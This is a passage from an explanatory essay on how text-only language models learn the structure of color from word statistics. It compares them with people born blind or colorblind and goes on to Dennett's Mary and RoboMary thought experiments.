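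This works in real text only if object words carry some information about hue. *Colourful Language* (2013) tested whether groups of related words occur most often with the color that people associate with them. In three collections of text, the most frequent color word matched that color for 31 to 38 percent of the groups, compared with roughly 10 percent for random guessing among about ten colors. The scores rose to between 48 and 60 percent when the choice was limited to "positive" colors, such as white and green, for positive words and "negative" colors, such as black and red, for negative words. Color words evidently carry a good deal of emotional meaning as well as hue.

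These modest scores probably understate the information a model could use. The test picks the color word that occurs most often near the target, which favors common words like "black" and "white", while M corrects for how common each word is. The theory only requires "green", and to a lesser extent "yellow" and "blue", to occur near "grass" more often than chance, even if another color word is more frequent there.

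### What the tests covered

Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Months formed a circle in both, and years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve with ripples. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading patterns varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts when association depends on geographic distance. Karkada and colleagues name the color wheel as an example of a ring and cite other researchers' findings on color, but they report no color experiment in the main text or appendices. They say the theory would apply to such cases if simple word statistics shape them.

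Color words are a harder case than months. They are unevenly spaced, and the exact formula requires even spacing, although the prediction held approximately for the states, which are unevenly spaced too. More importantly, black, white, gray and brown have no place on a ring of pure hues, so the vectors would have to represent lightness and saturation as well. Events can also disturb the symmetry. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so much text about those years, and politics could have a similar effect on "red" and "blue".

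Words with several meanings are a further problem, but context helps. When Gemma received "May" alone, the word's vector stayed away from the circle of months in every layer. In the sentence "The month of the year is May", it moved toward the circle over successive layers. "Orange" and "olive" could behave the same way. That would fit Abdou and colleagues' finding that color words matched CIELAB when a model received them in sentences but, on average, hardly matched it when the model received them alone.

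Researchers could easily test the theory directly with the same Wikipedia counts. They could check whether the association between color words falls with their distance in hue, then erase the entries between color words and see whether the ring still appears. The nearest existing evidence comes from two of the baselines that Abdou and colleagues used. Lists of each color word's pointwise mutual information with every other word matched CIELAB only weakly, and fastText's shorter vectors matched it slightly better. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the gap is too small to be strong evidence.

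Huh and colleagues offer a related argument for why text and images should lead to the same map. They consider an idealized world of separate events, each with exactly one word and one pixel color. The words then occur together exactly as often as the pixel colors do, so both have the same table of mutual information. They prove that a family of learning methods, trained to tell pairs that occur together from random pairs, learns vectors whose inner products equal this table plus a constant.

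Real color words break the one-to-one assumption, because "green" covers hundreds of distinguishable shades and writers mention only some of the colors they see. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that vectors learned from two kinds of data can agree only as far as the data share information. When they tested this with image captions, longer, more detailed captions gave language-model vectors that agreed better with image-model vectors. By this reasoning, text that uses mostly basic color terms should produce a coarse version of the map that pixels produce, which is roughly what models show.

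### A loop of color names

Color names form a ring in at least one large commercial model. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took names from Randall Munroe's *xkcd* color survey and put each into a short prompt about the color of an object. An OpenAI text-embedding model turned each prompt into a vector of 3,072 numbers. When the researchers reduced the vectors to the three directions of greatest variation, the names formed a bent loop in the order of the color wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red.

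The researchers first removed pale, very bright and grayish colors, names that did not obviously refer to a color, such as fruits and gemstones, and some outliers. Removing the grayish colors makes a hollow ring more likely, since they would probably fill its middle, but it can't explain why the hues are in the right order. The embedding model takes only text as input, but it may not have been trained only on text.

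A loop in the right order could still stretch some hues apart and squeeze others together. Modell and colleagues prove that distances along the loop match distances in hue, up to a single scale factor, if two assumptions hold. The first is that hues and vector directions correspond one to one and continuously, so a small change in hue means a small change in direction. The second is that for nearby hues, the cosine similarity of the vectors depends only on the distance d between the hues, in the same way everywhere on the ring:

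cosine similarity = g(d²), where g has a negative slope at zero

For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. The similarity at distance zero is 1, so for a small step it is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope. The squared length of the step is then −2g′(0)d². Adding up many small steps gives the theorem:

length along the loop = √(−2g′(0)) × length in hue

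On an ordinary circle of radius 1, two points d radians apart have a cosine similarity of about 1 − d²/2, which gives a slope of −½ and the correct scale factor of 1. The theorem does not cover straight-line distances across the loop, so it is compatible with poor scores on measures that use them.

The argument depends most on the second assumption, which has only weak support for colors. Modell and colleagues estimated distances along the loop by linking each vector to its nearest neighbors and adding up the lengths of the links on the shortest path. For dates of the year, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. For colors, they call a match with equal steps in hue only "weakly plausible". Even that required discarding all but a few directions, and the discarded directions often contained clear structure.

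How well the loop matches also depends on which distances the researchers compare it with. GPT-2's representations of 20th-century years did not match ordinary time, but they closely matched a logarithmic scale that gives recent years more room. Another scale may also fit color better, perhaps one that gives more room to hues with more names. So the order of the hues is well supported, but their spacing is not.

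### Which color words match best

If word statistics explain the match, the words that match CIELAB best should differ from the others in how people use them. Abdou and colleagues looked for such differences in a large collection of web text automatically labeled for grammar. They used a regression to predict each color word's RSA score, with a separate baseline for each model. They started with the word's frequency and added other features to see which improved the prediction.

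Color words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well. This fits the theory, because such phrases link "red" with soldiers and "black" with plague, which have little to do with hue. However, the paper defines the feature as an entropy, which is low for words that usually appear with the same few others, and reports a negative coefficient. Taken literally, this would mean that words in fixed phrases match better. The researchers may have reversed the scale before fitting.

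Other results support their interpretation. Scores were higher for color words that describe a wider variety of nouns and play more varied grammatical roles, and for those that writers more often use as adjectives right next to a noun, as in "a yellow banana". Under the theory, a word that describes many kinds of objects is associated with many other words that carry information about hue, so the peculiarities of any one phrase matter less.

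Sentences like "the banana is yellow" gave no measurable advantage. Abdou and colleagues had included them because such statements might substitute for seeing the object. The theory gives a reason to expect no effect. "Yellow" and "banana" also occur together in "she ate a yellow banana", so stating the color outright adds nothing special to the co-occurrence counts.

These results are tentative because they come from only 18 color words. The regression reuses the same words for every model, and the models largely agree on which words match well, so the repeated scores add little independent evidence. The regression accounts for differences between models but not between words, which probably makes the effects look more certain than they are. The lack of a detected effect for "the banana is yellow" could also mean that a real effect was too small to detect with so few words.

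### Warm and cool colors

Abdou and colleagues found that warm colors such as red, orange and yellow match CIELAB better than blue and green. They connect this with work on how efficiently people communicate colors. In *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017) describe a game in which a speaker names a color chip and a listener has to work out which chip the speaker means. The difficulty of a chip c is its average surprisal:

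S(c) = Σ P(w | c) × log₂ [1 / P(c | w)]

P(w | c) is the share of speakers who use the word w for chip c, and P(c | w) is the probability of chip c given the word w. Suppose everyone agrees that 5 chips are yellow and 20 are green. A yellow chip then has a surprisal of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and a green chip has a surprisal of log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. A listener who hears "green" therefore needs more guesses to find the right chip than one who hears "yellow".

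Gibson and colleagues calculated this for 80 chips in the 110 languages of the World Color Survey. They also collected data from speakers of English, Bolivian Spanish and Tsimane', the language of a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. The languages differed greatly in overall precision, with averages of 3.8 bits for English and 4.9 for Tsimane', but warm colors were easier to communicate than cool ones in all of them.

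One explanation is that people mostly talk about objects, and objects tend to be warm-colored. In 20,000 photographs in which people had marked the main object, object pixels were more often red, orange or yellow, while background pixels were more often blue or green. The more often a color belonged to an object, the lower its surprisal tended to be (correlations of −0.44 to −0.57). Speakers of Tsimane' also used color words more for manufactured things, such as cups and combs, than for fruit and vegetables. Color is especially useful for telling apart otherwise identical manufactured objects.

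Perception may play a role alongside usefulness. *Color Naming Reflects Both Perception and Need*, a reply to Gibson and colleagues, supports a role for communicative need, though for different reasons than theirs, and keeps one for perception. *Do we feel colours?*, a review of research on color and emotion, reports that people can detect smaller physical differences between warm colors than between cool ones. It also reports that all known languages have more basic categories for warm colors, while green and blue together cover half of color space.

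Either cause could affect a language model in the same way. When a region of color space has more words, and those words are used for more kinds of objects, text contains more evidence about how its colors are related. Abdou and colleagues suggest that the bias described by Gibson and colleagues reaches the models through word statistics. This fits the better results for warm colors in RSA, but warmth can't fully explain them, since violet and purple are also among the best-matched words.

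Abdou and colleagues also report that the linear mapping predicted chips with higher surprisal less accurately, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.17. This direct link between surprisal and their models is much weaker evidence, because surprisal and prediction accuracy both depend on the same naming data. Chips in a broad category like green have high surprisal because so many share a name, and the mapping predicts them badly for the same reason, whatever the word vectors contain.

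### How perception gets into text

The theory explains how a model can recover a ring that is already in the text. One way the ring gets there is through the naming of borderline colors. Some foxes, sunsets and rusty gates have a color between red and orange, so some writers call them red and others call them orange. The two words then occur near the same nouns. Hardly anyone hesitates between red and green, so those words share fewer nouns. Human color vision determines which colors are easy to confuse or to group under one name, and over billions of words writers' choices of name affect the counts of which words occur together. A model trained to predict the words learns the strongest patterns in these counts without seeing the colors.

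The structure the model recovers therefore reflects how people use color words. Perception shaped that usage, but so did the colors of common objects, the need to tell things apart, and the use of color words in the names of armies and plagues. This would explain why the match with CIELAB is real but weak. It would also explain why Loyola and colleagues found that the color geometry of text-only models agrees more across languages than it does with perceptual color space, although part of that difference may come from the measure they used.

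If this explanation is right, the model's color structure also depends on the color vision of the people who wrote its training text. If none of them could tell red from green, they would have used color words differently, and the same training would have produced a different arrangement of colors.

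## What people born blind or colorblind know about color

People born blind learn about color mostly from what sighted people say and write, so they are the nearest human counterpart to a text-only language model. On average, they arrange color names in almost the same circle as sighted people, although individuals differ widely. They often don't know the usual color of a particular thing, but they reason much like sighted people about why things have the colors they do.

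John Locke argued that no amount of explanation would make a blind person understand light and color, as Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. He thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow could use the word correctly and still believe it described the flower's texture.

### A circle from names alone

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, tested 48 students from colleges in and around New York. Sixteen had been totally blind since infancy, 16 had lost their sight later, typically around age 15, and 16 could see. Each student sorted 36 cards, one for every pair of nine color names, from the most similar pair to the least. Marmor then used a form of multidimensional scaling that makes one map for a group and calculates how well it fits each member.

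In all three groups, the color names formed a circle in roughly the order of the spectrum, from red through yellow, green and blue to violet. The main difference for the students born blind was that the neighboring colors gold and yellow traded places, as did purple and violet. The individual rankings varied much more.

| | Sighted | Blinded later | Born blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the rankings that the group's map explains | 79% | 72% | 44% |
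| Students for whom it explains more than half | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Best-fitting student | 87% | 79% | 83% |
| Worst-fitting student | 66% | 38% | 8% |

The best of the students born blind matched their group's color circle about as closely as sighted students matched theirs, but one blind student's ranking was almost unrelated to the group's circle. A group map hides this variation because errors that differ from person to person largely cancel out.

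Some of the variation among students probably has nothing to do with color. Students with higher verbal intelligence scores fitted their group's map better, with a correlation of 0.76 among the sighted students and 0.65 among those born blind. The sighted students all knew what the colors look like, so their differences presumably came in part from how carefully they sorted the cards.

The task also gave the students some help, because Marmor told them to treat two colors as similar if they blend into each other, which hints at the order of the hues. Language contains many clues to that order. English speakers say "bluish green" but not "bluish yellow", and the dictionary Marmor consulted describes yellow as less red than orange. A memorized rainbow is a less likely explanation for the students' results. Of the students born blind, five said they had used the spectrum or a color wheel and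 ten said they hadn't, and both groups produced about equally good circles. The mnemonic "Roy G. Biv" also leaves out gold, turquoise and purple, which were three of the nine color names.

Marmor's result was surprising because Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had presented a similar experiment in 1975 with a different outcome. They tested 14 sighted people, 11 colorblind people and only 6 people born blind. The blind participants' color names fell into a warm cluster and a cool cluster, with little order inside either. Marmor suspected that six people were too few to show the range of what blind people know, and her own data support this. Seven of her 16 students born blind fitted the circle well, but a random sample of six of the 16 would have a 45 percent chance of including at most two of those seven.

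Shepard and Cooper (1992) reported in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* that every totally blind participant's results fell outside the range for people with normal color vision, though some overlapped with those of colorblind people. But one participant, a rod monochromat who had only ever seen shades of gray, ranked the color names roughly as people with normal vision did. This is only one case, but it suggests that people can learn the color circle from language when their visual experience is otherwise fairly ordinary.

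Later work mostly supports Marmor's findings. Armin Saysani's 2017 thesis, *How the Blind "See" Colour*, found approximate color circles both for people born blind and for people who lost their sight later, and sensible groupings when the color names were more descriptive. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) cites a 2018 study of blind people's color concepts by Saysani and two colleagues, together with Marmor's study, as evidence that some blind people judge color similarity accurately enough to produce a color wheel. Marmor's students differed too much to support that claim for all blind people.

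None of these figures is directly comparable to the rank correlation of about 0.25 that Abdou and colleagues found for language models. Marmor's 44 percent measures how well blind students fit their own group's map, while the models' score measures agreement with CIELAB. For a fair comparison, a text-only model would have to do the same ranking task with the same nine names.

### When names and eyes disagree

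Shepard and Cooper asked people with red-green colorblindness to rank how similar colors are. Their rankings produced the usual color circle when they were given only the names, but the circle collapsed along its red-green direction when they saw the colors themselves. For people with normal vision, names and colors gave the same circle.

Saysani's thesis tested people with severe red-green colorblindness in more conditions: plain colored cards, cards with the color's name printed on them, and spoken names without cards. With plain cards, the red-green dimension was missing from their judgments. Printing the names on the cards brought part of it back. With spoken names alone, the map of their judgments did not differ significantly from that of people with normal vision.

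A colorblind person can know that red and green are very different and still see them as alike. Their similarity ratings therefore depend on whether they are judging color words or the colors themselves. The colorblind raters in the study by Kawakita and colleagues judged colors they saw, so their ratings provide little evidence of what they had learned from language. The closest human comparison for a text-only model is a person judging color names.

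### The color of a banana

Knowing that orange is close to red doesn't tell anyone what color a carrot is. Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of knowledge with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people, in a study that Barratt (2021) summarizes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. They asked for the common color of 54 things, from lemons to stop signs. They measured agreement within each group as the chance that two answers picked at random would be the same:

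agreement = Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of people who gave a particular color, and N is the total number of answers. If everyone says that bananas are yellow, the agreement is 1. If 10 of 20 people say yellow and the rest split evenly between green and white, it is (90 + 20 + 20) / 380, or 0.34.

The blind participants agreed with one another much less than the sighted ones did. In one example from this line of research, all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*).

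Blind and sighted participants gave much closer answers when Kim and colleagues asked how likely two randomly picked things of the same kind were to have the same color. Both groups thought this likely for stop signs and for natural things such as lemons, but less likely for cars. Blind participants gave somewhat lower ratings than sighted ones for real natural things, perhaps because they were less sure of the actual colors. The groups did not differ reliably for invented objects, which nobody could have heard about before.

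The invented objects matter most because participants could not answer by recalling facts. They apparently reasoned that a natural thing's color comes from what it is, that a stop sign needs its color to function, and that a car can be any color someone wants. Hauptman and colleagues conclude from this and related work that blind and sighted people tend to agree about appearance when it follows from a deeper cause. A banana's color doesn't follow from anything most people know about bananas, so a blind person has to learn it from other people.

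People may not often hear an animal's usual color mentioned. Speakers and writers tend to leave out what everyone already knows, a habit researchers call *reporting bias*. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) measured it in a large collection of spoken language, using the 30 animals from the study by Kim, Elli and Bedny. For 23 of the animals, the color speakers mentioned most often was not the usual one. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "gray elephant". When speakers gave a color for an animal, it was the usual one only 25 percent of the time.

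Reporting bias also caused errors in earlier language models. Paik and colleagues found in 2021 that the models of the time followed the frequencies in text more closely than people's judgments of what color things are. This problem is mostly gone in larger models. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, while some smaller models can still answer "green" for bananas. They cite *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) for the banana example.

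In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly each of 71 colors goes with a range of concrete and abstract concepts. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's. But they treat GPT-4 as a model that handles images as well as text, so the result doesn't show that text alone is enough to learn these associations.

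A large model can overcome reporting bias because it is trained on so much text. Few people mention the color of an axolotl, but some encyclopedia entry probably does, and one clear statement may outweigh many odd ones. Blind people can't rely on having come across that entry, so large models now seem to do better than people born blind on the usual colors of things. Blind people also make different kinds of mistakes from small models, since Hauptman and colleagues see no sign that blind people are misled by how often people mention a color.

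### How many colors does a fairy-tale book have?

If blind people infer an object's appearance from its purpose, they should also be able to guess how colorful it is. Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colors each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. One object in each pair benefits from having many colors, like a fairy-tale book or fruit candies, and the other doesn't, like an instruction manual or painkillers. They also asked GPT-4 the same questions.

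Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colors to objects that benefit from having many, and the effect was about the same size for each. A separate group of people rated how much having many colors helps each object serve its purpose. These ratings predicted the blind and sighted participants' answers about equally well (correlations of 0.82 and 0.84).

Agreement between groups varied more. In the table, the middle column shows correlations between individual people's answers and either the average answers of 40 other sighted people or GPT-4's answers. The last column compares group averages, using only the difference between the two objects in each pair.

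| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Hauptman and colleagues infer that people and models learn this information differently. The middle column is weak evidence for that. Averaging the answers of 40 people smooths out individual quirks, and the researchers don't mention averaging repeated answers from GPT-4 in the same way, so some of the gap between 0.59 and 0.50 may be noise. The last column is more interesting, because blind people agree moderately with both sighted people and GPT-4, while sighted people and GPT-4 hardly agree with each other. We would expect this if blind people understand what objects are for, as sighted people do, and rely on language, as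 GPT-4 does. But there are only 30 pairs, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.23 could shrink in a larger study.

The explanations differed too. A sighted participant mentioned the fairy-tale books at home, while a blind participant said that colors grab a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", which makes sense only from someone who has looked at manuals. The model evidently learned how sighted people justify such answers.

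Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but according to other accounts, its training data included images. The safer claim is that the model received only text in this experiment.

### Why blue is cold

People born blind also associate red with heat and blue with cold. To see whether text contains such associations, van Paridon and colleagues used ratings that Saysani and two colleagues had published in 2021. Twelve people born blind and 20 sighted people had rated nine color words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and calm to angry.

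The researchers then calculated where each color word falls on the same scales according to text alone. They used fastText, the method that gives every word a single fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" gives a direction that runs from cold to hot, and the cosine between that direction and a color word's vector shows which end the color is closer to:

position of blue = cos(hot − cold, blue)

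Suppose the vector for "hot" is (3, 1) and the vector for "cold" is (1, 3). Subtracting "cold" from "hot" gives the direction (2, −2). If the vector for "red" is (2, 1), its cosine with that direction is 0.32, on the hot side, and if the vector for "blue" is (1, 2), its cosine is −0.32, on the cold side.

The positions predicted the ratings of both groups. With vectors trained on fiction, a one-standard-deviation difference in position was associated with a difference of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. The effects fell only to 0.58 and 0.37 when the researchers accounted for how readily people name a color in response to an adjective, so the result did not depend on a few obvious pairs such as "green" and "unripe". In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan added 130 sighted students and found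 smaller effects, 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people.

Van Paridon and Lupyan also tested which sentences the associations come from by deleting some and training the vectors again. They first removed every sentence that contained both a color word and one of the adjectives, such as a sentence about lips turning blue with cold. Removing these sentences, about 1 percent of the text, made no meaningful difference. They then asked 100 students for words that connect a color with an adjective, such as "snow" for white and cold. Removing all sentences that contained the common answers made the predictions much worse.

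That second deletion removed 31 percent of the text, but it did more damage than another that removed 80 percent by taking out sentences with the words closest in meaning to the colors and adjectives. The connecting words themselves must therefore matter, not just the amount of text. A model can learn that white is cold from "white" near "snow" and "snow" near "cold", even if no sentence links white with cold. Karkada and colleagues found the same kind of robustness for months, which still formed a circle after the researchers erased the counts of months occurring together.

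These results show that text contains the information and that blind people's ratings partly follow it, but not whether blind people learn it by tracking which words occur together. Fiction predicted the ratings best, and transcribed speech, mostly news shows and talk radio, predicted them worst. But when van Paridon and colleagues tested 100 sighted students, the ratings of those who read more fiction were no closer to the fiction-based predictions than the other students' ratings. The text that best predicts the ratings may therefore not be where people get their associations.

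Some associations are weaker or missing in people born blind. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judge red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (2019), Saysani had participants match musical tones to color names. The blind participants chose much the same tones as sighted people, except that they did not distinguish red from green. It would be interesting to know whether text predicts this exception, since few people write about the pitch of a color.

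### Color metaphors

*Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), by Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, compared people with normal color vision, colorblind people, painters and GPT-3.5. They assigned colors to abstract words and made-up words, and interpreted common metaphors, such as being on red alert, and new ones, such as "a very pink party".

Colorblind people and people with normal color vision gave very similar answers. GPT-3.5 gave consistent answers, but they often differed from both groups'. According to Stanford's business school, the model linked "math" to blue more strongly than people did and overwhelmingly linked the made-up word "gricker" to green. It also struggled to explain new metaphors and to invert its own associations. USC Chan, a University of Southern California division that took part in the research, gives the examples "the meeting made him burgundy" and "the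 opposite of green." Painters were the most likely to explain new metaphors through experience of color.

In the AIhub interview *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that if colorblind people understood color language through word statistics alone, their answers should be closer to the model's than those of people with normal vision. Their answers weren't closer, so he concludes that colorblind people also draw on emotions, sounds and the colors or shades of gray they see.

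The conclusion is plausible, but most colorblind people see many colors and share a culture and a human body with everyone else, and this comparison can't show which of these matters. The Stanford account suggests that even limited experience of color is key to understanding what it means. People born blind are a better test of that claim, and in the colorfulness study they were closer to sighted people than GPT-4 was, even though they had never seen a color.

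GPT-3.5 is also a poor stand-in for language models in general. It is several generations old, and its trouble with unusual instructions, such as inverting an association, may reflect limited ability overall. Attributing that trouble to a lack of visual experience would require repeating the test with a more capable text-only model.

### Different ways of learning from language

When Marmor asked the students born blind how they had learned about colors, few mentioned lessons. They described chance conversations in which rubies or sunsets came up, and advice on how to dress for sighted people. In such conversations, a person can ask questions and be corrected at once, for example when a shirt clashes with the trousers. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict billions of words that people wrote for one another.

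Blind people can also connect what they hear about color to their other senses and experiences. Someone who has felt the heat of a fire and the cold of snow can relate them to "red hot" and "white with snow", and someone who has bought clothes or read to a child knows why people want things to be colorful. A text-only model has only descriptions of these experiences. The evidence from blind people therefore shows that a person can learn much of the structure of color without seeing it, mainly from language. Only tests of text-only models can show whether text is enough for a learner without a body, and even if a model's answers matched those of blind people perfectly, the model might have learned them in a different way.

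Brain scans suggest that sighted people, too, have color knowledge that comes from language. Alfonso Caramazza and his colleagues scanned blind and sighted volunteers while they answered questions about colors and rainbows. Harvard (2019) reports that people born blind processed "red" in the same areas as "justice", in a part of the brain that gets its information through language. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes research that found this language-based color knowledge in both blind and sighted people, plus a form derived from the senses in sighted people. A text-only model that agrees with sighted people about color names may be matching only the knowledge they share with blind people.

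Blind people may also know an object's color without using it to group objects. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2007 study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not sort them by color. Direct questions about color can miss this difference, in people and in models.

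Marmor expected that a person born blind who suddenly gained sight could not point to the red things in a room just from knowing how "red" relates to "orange" and "blue", however well they had learned the color names.

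## Dennett's blue banana and what it credits to Mary

In Dennett's story, Mary correctly names the first color she sees, which Marmor thought a newly sighted person could not do. Unlike Marmor's students, who knew how color words are related to one another, Mary knows every physical fact about color vision, including how her own brain will respond to each color. The story depends on that extra knowledge, and text-only language models have very little of it.

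### How Mary catches the trick

Dennett, in *Qualia Disqualified*, a chapter of his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, has Mary explain how she saw through the trick with the blue banana. She had already written down exactly what effect a yellow, blue or green object would have on her nervous system, so she knew what thoughts each would give her. The argument has seven steps:

1. Mary knows all the physical causes and effects of color vision.
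2. She therefore knows in advance how her nervous system would respond to a blue object and to a yellow one.
3. This covers all her reactions, including the thoughts she would be inclined to have.
4. She also knows that bananas are yellow.
5. When she looks at the banana, she notices that her reactions are the ones she predicted for blue.
6. She concludes that the banana is blue and that her captors are trying to trick her.
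7. Nothing about seeing blue surprises her, so she learns nothing about what it is like.

Dennett's opponents believe in *qualia*, felt qualities of experience that they think physical science leaves out. They can hardly object to step 3, because an inclination to think something is not one of these qualities. The controversial steps are 5 and 7.

Dennett defends step 5 by listing what Mary starts with. She has seen black, white and gray, she can distinguish an object's color from its gloss, and she knows exactly how each color would affect her nerve cells. She only has to find a way to recognize those effects "from the inside". Dennett thinks most readers can imagine her making a little progress. If only yellow would cause a certain noticeable reaction, she could tell that an object isn't yellow when she doesn't have that reaction. Since she knows all her reactions, not just the noticeable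 ones, he concludes that she could work her way to complete knowledge of the colors before seeing them.

That last step needs more justification. Mary may know that blue light would make a certain group of cells fire faster, but people can't feel how fast their cells are firing. She can use only the reactions she can notice, and nobody knows whether those are distinctive enough to identify every color. Her inclination to think "blue" doesn't help much either. Most people have that thought because they learned the word from blue things. Whether Mary has it depends on whether she can already recognize blue, so she can't use it to identify the color.

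### A modest claim and a strong one

Dennett uses the story to argue that people's intuition that Mary would be surprised proves nothing. He also makes the stronger claim that she could work out in advance what seeing blue is like.

In 1991 Dennett mostly defended the modest claim. He wrote that neither his ending nor Jackson's proves whether Mary learns something. He compared imagining a Mary who merely knows a great deal to imagining that someone is filthy rich in order to find out what would follow if she owned everything. He grants that any realistic Mary would learn something, because no realistic Mary would know everything physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Knut Nordby, a real-life color vision specialist who saw no colors, but however much he knew, his case therefore can't settle the matter.

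The modest claim is hard to dispute. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, calls his own premises highly plausible but admits that he can't prove them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Stoljar later added that we are badly placed to judge what Mary could deduce from the physical facts, because we don't know all of them ourselves. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *There's Something About Mary* raises the possibility that the case is contradictory, since the actual physical facts presumably rule out the existence of anyone who knows them all. A contradiction would undermine Dennett's ending as much as Jackson's.

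Dennett (2005) emphasizes the strong claim in "What RoboMary Knows", a chapter of his later book *Sweet Dreams*. He complains that many readers missed the point of the banana, which was that Mary had worked out exactly what it would be like for her to see each color. He jokes that she deduced the look of red in 4,765 steps and needed only 300 more for green. When an imaginary critic protests that there are no such proofs, Dennett asks him to show that there can't be. This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls the deduction impossible. But the lack of a proof that it's impossible isn't evidence that it can be done, so the challenge supports only the modest claim.

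Dennett found that most of his critics offered no argument. George Graham and Terry Horgan, for example, wrote that Mary would "surely" be surprised and delighted by the richness of her new experience, which is what he denies. William Lycan did offer an argument. He said that when people try to say what seeing blue is like, they end up saying "It's like *this*", and nobody can deduce what "this" refers to from impersonal scientific information. Dennett replied that a few words are enough to tell someone what to expect from a triangle, and a few thousand can convey Paris by moonlight. He saw no reason why a few million or billion words couldn't do the same for red.

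A triangle is easy to describe because being one only requires having three straight sides that meet. Dennett's reply works only if seeing red is also just a matter of structure and of causes and effects, which a long enough description could cover, while Lycan's argument works only if seeing red involves something more that no description could cover.

### RoboMary

To show how Mary might do it, Dennett replaces her with a robot. RoboMary is a standard Mark 19, a model that normally has color vision, except that her makers have fitted her with black-and-white cameras. Mark 19s store what they see as numbers in memory registers, using a code for about a million shades. RoboMary learns this code by studying what happens inside other Mark 19s when they look at colored objects.

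She then writes software that adds color to her own black-and-white images. When she looks at a ripe banana, the software finds the standard code for ripe bananas and writes it into the right pixels. She compares her registers with those of other Mark 19s looking at the same things, and corrects the errors. Eventually she gets color cameras and switches off the software. She notices no difference, and has to check that the new cameras are there.

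The blue banana would probably fool RoboMary while she was still using this software. The software looks up the usual color of bananas, so it would color the blue one yellow unless its shade of gray revealed the trick. She could detect the trick only with her new cameras, because the light from the banana itself would then determine the code in her registers.

The obvious objection is that RoboMary cheats by giving herself color experiences before her release. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* argues that, with the unlocked robot, Dennett has only moved the discovery earlier. A believer in qualia can accept that a clever Mary could make herself see red in her room and still hold that she would learn something new when she did.

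Dennett answers that it is hard to say what counts as cheating. Mary could see colored spots by rubbing her eyes. Or suppose she daydreams for hours, hits on what red looks like, checks it against everything she knows, and picks the red circle out of three. One could say she worked out what red is like, or that she first had to experience red in imagination. If every successful attempt counts as an experience of red, the claim that nobody can know what red is like without experiencing it is true by definition and tells us little.

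This is a good reply to people who rely on that rule, but Jackson had already said in 1986 that his argument doesn't rely on it. He claimed that Mary wouldn't *know* what it is like to see red, not that she couldn't *imagine* it. He said physicalism implies that she would know, without any feats of imagination.

Dennett's second version is meant to remove any suspicion of cheating. RoboMary's color system is now locked. Codes below 1,000 stand for shades of gray, and a program that she can't break removes all the others, so her registers can never hold a color, even an imagined one. She gets around this in four steps:

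1. She uses spare memory to build a complete model of herself, with its color system unlocked.
2. She looks at a ripe tomato, which appears gray to her, and records her total response, possibly thousands of temporary settings throughout her system. Dennett calls this state A.
3. She works out how the model would respond if it saw the tomato in red. This is state B.
4. She notes every difference between the two and adjusts herself until she is in state B.

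Dennett defines state B as the state that an experience of red would normally cause, including the ability to recognize red. It is not itself an experience of red or an act of imagining it. He compares RoboMary to "Swamp Mary", who has never seen red. A bolt of lightning happens to rearrange Swamp Mary's brain into the state that seeing a red rose would have produced, so when she first sees one, she reacts as if she had seen one before. RoboMary reaches the same state by hard work, and nothing surprises her when someone unlocks her color system and gives her color cameras.

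The locked version answers the charge that RoboMary has secretly seen red, but a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers it unnecessary. RoboMary gains only abilities in state B, such as recognizing and remembering red, and these do not threaten physicalism however she acquires them. Physicalism is threatened only if Mary learns a new *fact*.

### Deducing it or putting oneself in the state

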